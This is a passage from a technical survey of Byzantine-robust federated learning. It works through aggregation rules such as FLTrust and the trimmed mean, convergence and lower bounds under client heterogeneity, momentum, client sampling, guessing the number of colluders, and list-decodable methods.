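The server can also learn the clients' weights along with the model. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, look for weights that minimise the weighted sum of the clients' losses after the next training step. They limit the size of each weight and the number of clients with a positive weight. In the running example, a maximum weight of 1/16 and a maximum of 16 clients would force the server to drop 4 clients and weight the rest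 equally. A higher limit on individual weights lets the server give more weight to clients whose data are otherwise underrepresented.

Each training step needs two exchanges with the clients. The server first computes a trial model using the current weights. The clients report their losses and gradients at that model, and the server adjusts the weights before it takes the real step.

For small steps, the method favours clients that report low losses and sets of gradients whose weighted average is long. An average is long if the gradients are long and point the same way, so this method also rewards agreement. Suppose all 20 gradients have length 1, all clients report the same loss, and 4 colluders send identical gradients perpendicular to every benign one. If the average cosine between benign gradients is below 1/9, keeping the colluders and 12 benign clients satisfies the objective better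 than keeping all 16 benign clients.

The resilience theorem assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest benign one. A server could approximate this condition by shortening long gradients. For n clients, f of them Byzantine, the theorem bounds the distance between the expected aggregate and the mean benign gradient if n is at least 2f + 2. This bound grows with the number of colluders even if their share stays the same. If H is the root-mean-square distance of the benign clients' expected gradients from their mean, the bound is at least 6H for 4 colluders out of 20 clients and 19H for 40 out of 200. The trimmed mean's worst-case error is 0.58 benign standard deviations in both cases.

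There are two other reasons for caution about the theorem. It applies to the best possible weights, while the algorithm only takes a step towards them. The proof outline also contains an identity that is wrong as printed. For a single client with a weight of 1, the left side is the squared length of its gradient and the right side is minus that amount. The error may be only in the outline, but the bound needs checking before anyone relies on it.

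The experimental results look better than the theorem. In a digit-recognition test with 10 clients, 4 of them malicious, the malicious clients' weights stayed low while the benign clients' weights settled at stable values. Parsa and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed existing ones across five attacks and two datasets.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server with some clean data of its own can use it to estimate the right direction instead of inferring it from the clients. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small trusted dataset, usually 100 examples, and computes its own update from it in every round. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, or zero if that is negative. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update and averages them, weighted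 by trust score.

Every update that counts is therefore within 90 degrees of the server's update, so the average can't point against the server's update even if all the clients collude, though it can be almost perpendicular to it. Colluders can also get more trust than benign clients, whose updates are noisy. If the benign cosines are 0.3 and the colluding ones are 0.7, 4 colluders among 20 clients get 37% of the total trust.

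The theorem for FLTrust allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that each client takes one step per round, and that all clients' data and the trusted data come from the same distribution. Its bound on the final error in the parameters is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100. The number of benign clients doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem doesn't show that using the clients' updates is better than training on the trusted data alone.

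The theorem also seems to lack a condition on the learning rate. It implies that the model approaches the optimum at a speed that doesn't vanish as the learning rate goes to zero, which is impossible because the model would then hardly move. The main term in the formula for this speed matches a gradient step with a learning rate of μ/(2L²), where μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the loss's curvature, but the theorem's condition for convergence fails at that learning rate.

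On digit images spread unevenly among 100 clients, FLTrust had an error of 5%, compared with 21% for training on the trusted data alone, so the clients' updates did help. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, an attack tailored to FLTrust raised its error from 18% to 20%. Under the same attack, the error was 58% for Krum, 69% for the trimmed mean and 82% for the median. On evenly distributed digits, FLTrust's error stayed at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious.

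Cao and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using the unevenly distributed digits. When they let negative cosines count, the error rose to 28% without an attack and to at least 90% with one. When they left out the rescaling, attackers who sent very long updates raised the error to 94%. When they added the server's own update to the average with a trust score of 1, the tailored attack caused an error of 94%, compared with 6% for the standard method.

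FLTrust works only if the trusted data are reasonably similar to the clients' data as a whole. Even with representative trusted data, a server can wrongly reject benign updates when individual clients have very different data. Fung and colleagues tested a stricter check, which rejects updates that reduce accuracy on 10,000 trusted digits. When each of 10 benign clients had images of a single digit, the check gave negative scores to 9 of them, as well as to all 5 fake clients. FLTrust should reject fewer benign updates, since it gives some weight to any update with a positive cosine, but Cao and colleagues tested it on less extreme differences. In their uneven digit experiment, about half of each client's images showed a single digit.

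## From one round to a trained model

A robustness coefficient limits the colluders' influence on one aggregate, but training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, and each round starts from the model the previous one produced. The accumulated error usually stays bounded, because the benign gradients push the model back more strongly the further it moves from the benign optimum. But the errors don't cancel out, and the model can settle where the benign gradients just balance the error the colluders cause. Further rounds then bring it no closer to the optimum.

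### Robust gradient descent

Most theorems about whole training runs cover a simplified version of federated averaging. All n clients take part in every round, each benign client sends the gradient of its loss over all its data, and the server combines the n vectors using a robust rule and takes one step. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound for this method that holds even when the losses are non-convex. They assume that the curvature of the loss is at most L and the variance V of the benign gradients is at most G² for every model.

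Let m be the mean of the benign gradients, which is also the gradient of the average benign loss. If the rule has coefficient κ and the learning rate is 1/L, the model that the server returns after T rounds satisfies

‖m‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LD/T,

where D is the amount by which the starting loss exceeds its lowest possible value. The theorem bounds the gradient rather than the loss because finding the lowest point of a non-convex loss is intractable in general.

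The main idea of such proofs fits in one inequality. If R is the aggregate, a step of R/L lowers the benign loss by at least

(‖m‖² − ‖R − m‖²) / (2L).

The loss therefore falls whenever the benign gradient is longer than the error in the aggregate. The squared error is at most κG², and the loss can't fall by more than D in total, so the average of ‖m‖² over the T rounds is at most κG² + 2LD/T. The theorem has larger constants because it concerns one particular model. The server has no access to m, so it returns the model at which the aggregate was shortest.

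### The error that more rounds do not remove

The term 4LD/T vanishes as training continues, but 4κG² does not. To see why, suppose the model has one parameter, w, and each benign client's loss is (μ/2)(w − c)², where c is the value that best fits its own data. Twelve benign clients have c = 0 and four have c = s, so the average benign loss is lowest at w = s/4. The four colluders behave exactly like the twelve clients with c = 0.

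In every round, 16 of the 20 updates are identical, so a rule with finite κ must return their common value. The model converges to 0 instead of s/4. The squared benign gradient at 0 is G²/3, and more training does not reduce it, because the colluders cause an error in the same direction every round.

The server would receive the same updates if the four clients with c = s were the colluders and the benign optimum were 0. It could cut the worst-case excess loss to a quarter by stopping at s/8, halfway between the two possible optima. But no algorithm can find the benign optimum in both cases, because the updates are identical. Allouah and colleagues note that, in general, every algorithm has a worst-case squared gradient of at least order (f/n)G².

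If all benign clients have the same loss, their full gradients are identical and G is 0. Robust gradient descent with any rule that has finite κ then approaches a stationary point of the benign loss (a point where the gradient is zero) despite the colluders.

### When disagreement grows with the gradient

A constant limit on the variance of benign gradients is a strong assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that it fails even in a least-squares regression with two clients and one parameter, w. Each client has one example, an input x and a target y, with loss ½(wx − y)². The first client has x = 1 and y = 0, so its gradient is w. The second has x = 0 and y = 1, so its gradient is always 0. The mean gradient is w/2 and the variance is w²/4, which grows without limit as w does.

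They therefore use a more flexible condition called (G, B)-dissimilarity, which requires that for every model

V ≤ G² + B²‖m‖².

G limits the disagreement when the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast the disagreement can grow with the average gradient. The regression example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

Under this condition, the squared error of the aggregate is at most κ(G² + B²‖m‖²). Comparing this with ‖m‖² shows that the loss is certain to fall as long as

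‖m‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

If κB² is 1 or more, the permitted error is at least as long as the gradient at every model, so the argument guarantees no progress at all. If κB² is below 1 and the benign loss has curvature of at least μ, the final excess loss is at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)),

plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The rate of shrinkage is proportional to 1 − κB². With κ = 1/3 and B² = 1, the bound therefore takes about 1.5 times as many rounds to settle as it would with B = 0. Whether colluders can always slow training in this way is an open question.

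### Two scenarios that look the same

Half is the breakdown point for a single round, but training can fail with fewer Byzantine clients. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite excess loss once

f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

Their proof divides the clients into three blocks. The first f clients have steep losses with their minimum at a point z, the middle n − 2f have flatter losses with their minimum at 0, and the last f have steep losses with their minimum at 0. If the last f clients are Byzantine, the benign optimum lies towards z, but if the first f are Byzantine, it lies at 0. The server receives the same information in both cases, so any model it returns will miss one of these optima by at least half the distance between them.

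The remaining step is to find how far apart the optima can be without violating (G, B)-dissimilarity. The calculation is easiest when the middle losses are completely flat, a limiting case of the published construction. With 4 Byzantine clients out of 20, the first scenario has 12 benign clients whose gradients are always 0 and 4 whose gradients are proportional to w − z. The variance of these gradients is exactly 3 times the squared mean, wherever z is. If B² is 3 or more, the condition therefore allows z to be arbitrarily far from 0, and no algorithm can limit the excess loss.

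Suppose a parameter matters only for a disease that 4 of the 16 benign hospitals treat. The other 12 hospitals have no data relevant to that parameter, so they can't help outvote 4 colluders. The colluders make up a fifth of all clients but half of those whose updates affect the parameter. Fake clients exploited the same weakness in the digit experiment of Fung and colleagues, where only one benign client held any images of a 1.

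Below the breakdown point, the distance between the optima is limited, and Allouah and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess loss of any algorithm is at least

f·G² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

With 4 of 20 clients colluding and B² = 1, the proof gives the steep losses a curvature of 2μ and the flatter ones a curvature of 2μ/3, so the average benign loss has curvature μ in both scenarios. The dissimilarity condition then allows z to be √2·G/μ from 0, which puts the two optima about 0.71G/μ apart. A model halfway between them has an excess loss of G²/(16μ) in either scenario, and any other model has a higher excess loss in at least one of them.

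The table compares the lower bound with what gradient descent achieves using the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly 1/3 when 4 of 20 clients collude.

| B² | Breakdown point | Excess loss that no algorithm can rule out | Guarantee with the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | G²/(24μ) | G²/(6μ) |
| 1 | 33% | G²/(16μ) | G²/(4μ) |
| 2 | 25% | G²/(8μ) | G²/(2μ) |
| 3 | 20% | unlimited | none |

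The last two columns differ by a factor of four in every row where both are finite. For B = 0, the earlier example explains the whole difference, because a robust rule has to follow the 16 identical clients, while an unrestricted algorithm could stop halfway.

Allouah and colleagues did not know of a rule with the smallest possible κ, so they could guarantee an error of the right order only when the share of colluding clients was some way below the breakdown point. When 4 of 20 clients collude, the published coefficient for the trimmed mean is 2.67, and their theorem covers only B² below 0.375. With the exact coefficient, the theorem covers every B² below 3, so the trimmed mean works up to the breakdown point.

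B is hard to determine in practice. For convex losses, the condition always holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any benign client's loss. If L_max is 10 times μ, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of 1/21, so one Byzantine client among 20 would be too many. But the formula can be far too pessimistic, because it gives a B² of at least 1 even when all clients hold the same data and the true value is 0.

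Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 10 benign clients, each holding images of only one digit. The server used nearest neighbour mixing followed by one of four standard rules. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, well below one half. A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2. These failures don't show that every algorithm would have failed there, because mixing has a larger κ than the minimum, so its guarantee stops holding at a smaller Byzantine fraction.

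They also compared their bound with measured losses in a least-squares task that had 20 benign clients and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. The predicted and measured losses rose similarly as the Byzantine share increased. However, when more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the predicted loss exceeded the loss at the start of training, so the bound was no longer useful.

### Noise from random batches

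Clients usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of their data, which adds noise with variance σ² to each benign gradient. Plain averaging would mostly cancel this noise, but the noise also makes benign updates harder to distinguish from malicious ones. Colluders can hide a small bias within the noise and repeat it every round.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the squared gradient then settles at or below a level of order

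κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

The noise therefore leaves a permanent error even if all benign clients draw on the same data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2021 that any permutation-invariant method has an error of at least order (f/n)σ². Such a method would produce the same model if the clients swapped identities between rounds, so it can't use a client's earlier behaviour.

Local momentum is a simple way to use that history. Each benign client sends a running average of its gradients,

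new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient,

and the server applies its usual rule to these averages. After many rounds, the noise in a client's average has a variance of σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is σ²/19 for β = 0.9 and σ²/199 for β = 0.99. The differences between clients' data do not shrink in this way, because they push a client's gradients in much the same direction every round.

The old gradients in the average come from earlier models, so a high β is safe only if the model moves slowly. Ruan and colleagues therefore bring β closer to 1 as they reduce the learning rate. The part of the error due to noise then vanishes over a long run, leaving a squared gradient of order

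κG²/(1 − κB²).

Momentum works better for 20 hospitals that take part in every round than for phones, because a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

Their experiments support this division of the error into two parts. They trained a digit classifier with 17 clients and several robust rules, first without any attack. When clients had very different data and used batches of 64 examples, momentum made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed noticeably below that of plain averaging. When clients had similar data and computed each gradient from a single example, momentum improved the robust rules from much worse than averaging to about as good. With 4 Byzantine clients, very different data and single-example gradients, momentum consistently helped against three attacks, but accuracy always stayed below that of averaging only the benign clients. They found the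 same pattern on the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

The gap in the runs without an attack comes from robustness itself. Ruan and colleagues cite a result by Yang and colleagues (2025) that the squared error of a robust rule that tolerates f colluders among n clients can reach at least f/(n − f) times the variance of the updates, even if all clients are benign. For a rule that tolerates 4 colluders out of 20, that is a quarter of the variance, not much less than the third that colluders can cause.

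### The worst rule and the best algorithm

Ruan and colleagues call their bounds tight because they also prove matching lower bounds. For any κ, G and B with κB² < 1, they construct a training problem and a κ-robust rule for which the error is at least of order κG²/(1 − κB²). The rule makes a permitted error every round and always skews the model in the same way. In a synthetic test with one parameter and no Byzantine clients, they used a rule built to make exactly the permitted error, and the final error grew with both κ and B², as the formula predicts.

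These lower bounds limit what can be concluded from κ alone, but a particular rule with a published coefficient of κ may perform better. For the geometric median with 4 of 20 clients colluding, the published coefficient is 7.11. If B = 0, this guarantees a squared gradient of at most 7.11G² after a long run with full gradients. The example with 16 identical clients shows that the squared gradient can be as high as G²/3. The true worst case could be anywhere between these two values.

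The lower bound on the error, f·G²/(8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)), applies to every algorithm that learns about the clients only from what they send. No aggregation rule can beat it, so an operator who needs a smaller error would have to reduce f, make the benign clients' data more alike, or obtain some trusted information.

### The cost in gradient computations

Robust rules can also make training slower. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error that never vanishes from the error that more computation can remove. For B = 0, the only case they consider, they prove that the permanent error, measured by the length of the gradient, is at least of order √κ·G for the worst κ-robust rule.

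To bring the gradient's length within ε of its permanent level on a non-convex loss, each benign client has to compute a number of random-batch gradients of at least order

LD × (κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²).

The last term is the optimisation error that would remain without noise. The middle term is the error noise adds when the server can average it over the n − f benign clients. The first term is the extra error from using a robust rule. It doesn't fall as the number of clients grows, because the definition of κ allows an error proportional to the variance of individual updates, however many there are.

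For 4 colluders out of 20 and κ = 1/3, the two noise terms have coefficients of 0.333 and 0.063, so robustness increases the noise-related computation about sixfold, ignoring constants. With 40 colluders out of 200, the second coefficient falls to 0.006 but the first stays the same. Having ten times as many clients therefore reduces each client's noise-related computation by only about 14%, compared with 90% if there were no colluders.

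These figures also describe the worst κ-robust rule. For strongly convex losses, the corresponding term in Shi and colleagues' bound is κσ²/ε². They report that Alistarh and colleagues (2018) derived α²σ²/ε² for the best rule that ignores clients' identities, under different assumptions, including bounded gradients. At α = 0.2 and κ = 1/3, the coefficient is 0.33 in the first term and 0.04 in the second, so a well-chosen rule might avoid much of the extra work.

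Shi and colleagues also design training methods that they say match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The methods use variance reduction, which makes gradients less noisy, and Nesterov's acceleration, which speeds up gradient descent. The claim holds for non-convex losses, but for strongly convex losses, their own summary of the results includes extra factors that depend on the condition number L/μ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The permanent error is multiplied by √(L/μ) and the noise terms by (L/μ)^(3/2). If L/μ is 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000, so the lower and upper bounds can still be far apart.

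### Backdoors within the bounds

All these theorems concern the average benign loss or its gradient, and a backdoor may hardly affect either. Suppose 4 of 20 clients collude, B² = 1, μ = 1 and G = 0.5. The trimmed mean then guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.0625. This guarantee still allows a backdoor that raises the loss by 5 on inputs with the trigger, if such inputs make up at most 1.25% of the benign data.

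Strong convexity provides some protection. If the loss has curvature of at least μ = 1 in every direction, an excess loss of 0.0625 means that the parameters are at most about 0.35 from the benign optimum. But this bound loosens as μ shrinks, and μ is close to zero if benign data barely constrain some direction.

For neural networks, the theorems usually guarantee only that the gradient is small. A network with a backdoor can be a stationary point of the benign loss just as a clean one can, so colluders could steer training towards a network with a backdoor and the theorem would still hold.

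### Performance on unseen data

The bounds so far concern the loss on the clients' training data. The loss on new data also depends on the generalisation error, which is the difference between the two. Boudou and colleagues bound this difference through uniform stability, the sensitivity of the loss to a single benign training example. If each client has N examples, no example produces a gradient longer than C, and the loss is convex, they bound this sensitivity after T rounds with learning rate η by

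2ηC²T × (√κ + 1/((n − f)N)).

Here κ relates the squared error to the largest variance in any one direction instead of the total variance, but it still can't be below f/(n − 2f). For strongly convex losses, the factor ηT becomes 1/μ, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

With 4 Byzantine clients out of 20 and 1,000 examples per client, √κ is at least 0.58, while 1/((n − f)N) is about 0.00006. The robustness term is therefore over 9,000 times the ordinary term, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The bound is probably very loose for clients with similar data, because the proof replaces the standard deviation of the benign gradients with its largest possible value, C.

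For poisoned data, Boudou and colleagues replace √κ with f/(n − f) if the server averages n − f selected updates. Some instability remains because a tiny change can alter which updates the server selects. They illustrate this with three clients and a rule that averages the two updates closest to each other. Suppose a benign client with 100 examples sends 0 and the other two clients, one of them poisoned, send −1 and 0.99. The aggregate is 0.495. Changing one of the benign client's examples can shift its update to −0.01, which is closer to −1 than to 0.99, so the aggregate becomes −0.505. If this happens every round, the training runs with and without the changed example move in opposite directions.

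Byzantine clients can make two nearly identical training runs diverge further than poisoned clients can, because they can react during training. In the proof for f ≥ n/3, they observe the benign updates and change their behaviour as soon as one training example differs between the runs. Poisoned clients have to fix their data before training starts, and their updates remain gradients of a smooth loss. These restrictions limit how far the runs can diverge, but they don't help much with the training loss, which depends on how accurate each step is.

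Boudou and colleagues also construct data for which this difference appears in the generalisation error. For f ≥ n/3, the worst Byzantine attack causes an error at least on the order of (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)) times as large as any poisoning attack does. This factor is about 2 when 8 of 20 clients are Byzantine and about 16 when 499 of 1,000 are. The absolute effect may be small, however, because the generalisation error in their construction is the stability value divided by 4(n − f), which is 48 when there are 12 benign clients.

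*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that reacting to individual examples matters. In its setting, clients add random noise to protect their data. A little noise makes the generalisation error worse, but a lot improves it. The turning point comes when Byzantine clients can no longer reliably detect whether a particular example is in a benign client's data. The paper also notes, citing earlier work, that momentum can reduce stability. Momentum might therefore lower the training loss under attack while making performance on new data less predictable, and nobody has yet quantified this trade-off for robust rules.

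*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives bounds on generalization error for networks without a server, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. The bounds hold as long as the benign clients remain connected to each other without relying on Byzantine ones.

In systems with a server, cryptography could remove some of the extra danger from Byzantine clients. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A colluder would then have to rely on poisoned data, which these proofs can't detect.

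## When the size of the group is unknown, varies by round or exceeds half

The guarantees so far assume that the server knows f, the number of colluders, or at least an upper limit on it. The trimmed mean and Krum, for example, take this number as an input. In practice the server has to guess it. If the guess is too low, the colluders' influence may have no limit, and if it is too high, the model loses accuracy unnecessarily. Guessing is harder when the server samples clients, because the number of colluders changes from round to round. If colluders outnumber benign clients, no aggregation rule can protect a single model, though the server can sometimes keep a short list of models that includes a good one.

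### Guessing too low or too high

Let f̂ be the number of colluders that the server sets its rule to tolerate. Suppose it uses a trimmed mean with f̂ = 3, but 4 of 20 clients collude. In each coordinate, the server discards the three highest and three lowest values and averages the other 14. If all four colluders send very high values, one of those values stays in the average, so they can shift the result as far as they like. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that underestimating the number of colluders can make a whole training run diverge.

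If f̂ is at least f, every rule that tolerates f̂ colluders has a robustness coefficient of at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The proof is the same as the earlier one with zeros and ones, except that f̂ clients send 1 although only f collude. The ones can then make up a fraction f̂/(n − f) of the benign updates.

The same paper applies Krum after nearest neighbour mixing to get a rule whose coefficient is at most 84 times this bound. The trimmed mean's coefficient equals the bound, by the same argument as for f̂ = f.

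The table shows this coefficient for 20 clients.

| Colluders tolerated, f̂ | Coefficient if nobody colludes | Coefficient if 4 collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.29 |

The median doesn't need an estimate of f, but it has the same drawback as a trimmed mean that overestimates f. With 20 clients, the median is the average of the two middle values, which is the same as the trimmed mean with f̂ = 9. Its coefficient with 4 colluders is therefore 1.29, the bottom of the range given earlier.

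Guessing too high also affects the finished model. If the benign gradients have a variance of at most G² and the loss has curvature of at least μ, the lower bound on the final excess loss is f̂G²/(2μ(n − f − f̂)). With 4 colluders among 20 clients, raising the guess f̂ from 4 to 8 triples this bound, from G²/(6μ) to G²/(2μ).

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

The middle column of the table describes a server that defends against an attack that does not happen. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves the limit that Ruan and colleagues cite, a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f̂) even if every client is benign. It also proves a matching limit on how well gradient descent with a robust rule can converge.

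*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* tests both kinds of mistake. The server trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 10%.

| f̂ | Very different data, no attackers | Very different data, 4 attackers | Similar data, no attackers | Similar data, 4 attackers |
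|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 65.6 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

With 4 attackers and very different data across clients, underestimating the number of attackers by one reduced accuracy by 43 percentage points, while overestimating it by three reduced accuracy by 11. When clients had similar data, overestimating by three reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. A server that is unsure of the number of attackers, f, should therefore guess high, especially if its clients have similar data. The choice is much less clear if their data differ greatly and attacks are unlikely, because tolerating even 4 attackers reduced accuracy by 17 points when there were none.

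Oddly, with very different data and f̂ = 4, accuracy was 6 points higher with attackers than without them. The attackers in this test sent random noise, and their values were probably so extreme that the trimming mostly removed them instead of benign values. With no attackers, the server discarded 8 of 16 benign values in each coordinate, but with 4 noisy attackers it would have discarded only about 4 of 12. Colluders who stayed within the benign range would not have raised accuracy as much.

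### Sampling a different group each round

Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients collude and the server samples 20 clients at random each round. On average, 2 of the 20 are colluders, but some samples contain many more. The number of colluders in a sample approximately follows a binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly k is

(number of ways to choose k of 20) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding up the terms gives a 4.3% chance of more than 4 colluders and a 0.0007% chance (about 1 in 140,000) of at least 10, which is half the sample. The exact chances are slightly lower because the server doesn't pick the same client twice.

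| Colluders tolerated per round, f̂ | Chance of more in one round | Expected number of such rounds in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3% | 43 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.24% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 7 | 0.042% | 0.42 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.006% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 9 | 0.0007% | 0.007 | 0.7% |

When a tenth of the clients collude, a rule that tolerates colluders in up to a fifth of its inputs would still have its limit exceeded in about 43 of 1,000 rounds. In any of those rounds, the colluders could move the model arbitrarily far. Setting f̂ to 9 makes this unlikely, but the extra tolerance has a drawback in every round. In a typical round with 2 colluders, the trimmed mean's coefficient rises from 0.29 with f̂ = 4 to 1 with f̂ = 9.

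Very small samples are particularly risky. If 10% of clients colluded and the server sampled one client at random per round, the chance of picking no colluder in 100 rounds would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large a sample has to be. Suppose the server wants the chance that colluders ever reach half of a sample to be at most ε over T rounds. If a share α of all clients collude, it is enough to sample

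ln(4T/ε)/D + 2 clients, where D = −½ ln(4α(1 − α)),

with the fraction rounded up. For 1,000 rounds and ε = 1%, this comes to 28 clients when 10% collude, 60 when 20% do, 150 when 30% do and 634 when 40% do. The formula is somewhat cautious, since the table shows that 20 clients are enough in the first case if the rule tolerates 9 colluders. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds and doesn't depend on the total number of clients, so 28 would also be enough for a million phones. Allouah and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor for large systems in which the server samples clients uniformly.

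The error can still be large even when colluders never form a majority of the sample. In one of their examples, 15 of 150 clients are Byzantine and training lasts 500 rounds. The formula requires a sample of 26, and the server sets its rule to tolerate 11. No rule can then have a coefficient below 11/4 = 2.75, compared with 15/120 = 0.125 if all 150 clients took part. Larger samples lower this bound because the share of colluders in each sample stays closer to the overall share. Beyond a second threshold, a larger sample reduces the error due to colluders by at most a constant factor. For 10% colluders, 1,000 rounds and ε = 1%, that threshold is 389 clients. In ordinary federated learning, by contrast, sampling more clients keeps reducing the leading term of the error.

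In a test of the first threshold on handwritten characters, 30 of the 150 clients were Byzantine. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, while the formula gives a threshold of 57.

Momentum helps little when clients rarely take part, but taking several local steps can partly replace it. A client that takes K sufficiently small steps sends roughly the sum of K gradients, and averaging those gradients reduces the variance of their noise from σ² to σ²/K. The permanent error in the theorem is of order κ(σ²/K + G²), so extra steps reduce the part due to noise but not the part due to differences between clients' data. In the experiments, increasing K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

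### Reusing updates from absent clients

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) avoids colluding majorities by giving the aggregation rule an input from every client in every round. The server stores each client's latest momentum vector. In each round, each client sends a new vector with probability p, and the server applies its robust rule to all the stored vectors, old and new. If 100 of 1,000 clients collude, the rule always receives 100 colluding vectors out of 1,000, so its coefficient can be as low as 100/800 = 0.125 even if only 20 clients respond.

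The clients send no more than they would otherwise, but the server must store a vector for every client. For a model with a million parameters, that is a billion numbers for 1,000 clients and a trillion for a million phones. The stored vectors also become outdated. If 20 of 1,000 clients respond per round, p is 0.02 and a client goes about 50 rounds between updates on average.

For a share α of Byzantine clients, Otsuka and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient settles at or below a level of order

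αG²/p.

At p = 0.02, this is 50 times the level for full participation. The error due to random batches vanishes over a long run. The proof assumes that benign gradients have a bounded length. This assumption, which the paper acknowledges is strong, rules out even a simple quadratic loss unless the model stays within a limited region.

They also state a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm and conclude that the factor 1/p is unavoidable. This seems too strong for long training runs. A server could leave the model unchanged until it had sampled every client at least once, then apply a robust rule to all the gradients and take a step. It would need many more rounds, but its final error would be the same as with full participation. The lower bound may therefore need a limit on the number of rounds or on what the server can do between steps.

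In the main experiment, 5 of 25 clients were Byzantine and each client took part in half of the rounds on average. At that rate, Byzantine clients make up at least half of the participants in about 1 round in 500. Robust versions of federated averaging, with and without momentum, diverged after about three passes through the data, while the delayed method had the highest final accuracy against all six attacks. But because clients took part so often, a client's vector was rarely more than a few rounds old. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works for phones that take part at most once in 50 rounds.

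The colluders themselves may also change, for instance if an attacker loses some devices and takes over others. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) allows a different set of machines to be faulty in each round and proves that its method works as long as the number of faulty machines in any round stays slightly below half. Stored vectors are more vulnerable to such changes because a malicious vector stays in the server's memory after the attacker has lost the device. The stored vectors could therefore include more malicious ones than there are colluders at any one time.

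### Why a colluding majority rules out a single answer

Suppose 12 of 20 clients collude. Eight of the colluders could behave exactly like benign clients whose data favour a different model. The server then can't tell which of the two groups of eight is benign, just as it can't at the breakdown point, and the colluders can choose their false data so that no single model works well for both groups.

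When the updates alone don't show which clients are benign, the server can use outside information. This can come from a trusted dataset on the server, as in FLTrust, or from the benign clients, since each can rely on its own data. The server can't tell which clients' evaluations to trust, but it can offer several models and let each client choose.

This is the idea behind list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is good. If a share γ of the clients are benign, up to 1/γ groups of that size can each look like the benign one, so the list generally has to be about that long. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models, where q is at least 1/γ rounded down, and repeats the following steps:

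1. It picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, from which the server makes a new model.
3. The server adds the new model to the list and sends all q + 1 models to every client.
4. Each client votes for one model. Benign clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
5. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

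With 8 benign clients out of 20, γ is 0.4 and q can be 2, so each vote is between three models. If all 8 benign clients vote for the same model, the colluders can only remove it by giving each of the other two at least 9 votes (ignoring ties), which takes 18 votes when they have 12.

### What the list guarantees

Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that benign clients hold equal amounts of data, and that the loss is strongly convex with curvature between μ and L. It also assumes that each benign client estimates a model's loss to within η with probability at least r, independently of the others. The server must know a lower bound on γ.

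Let δ be the chance that the vote removes the best model in a given round although every other model is clearly worse. With probability at least 1 − δT, no such failure occurs in T rounds. The list then contains a model whose expected excess loss is at most about

e^(−γμT/(qL)) × D + q(4ηL + σ²)/(2μγ),

where D is the excess loss of the starting model and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise.

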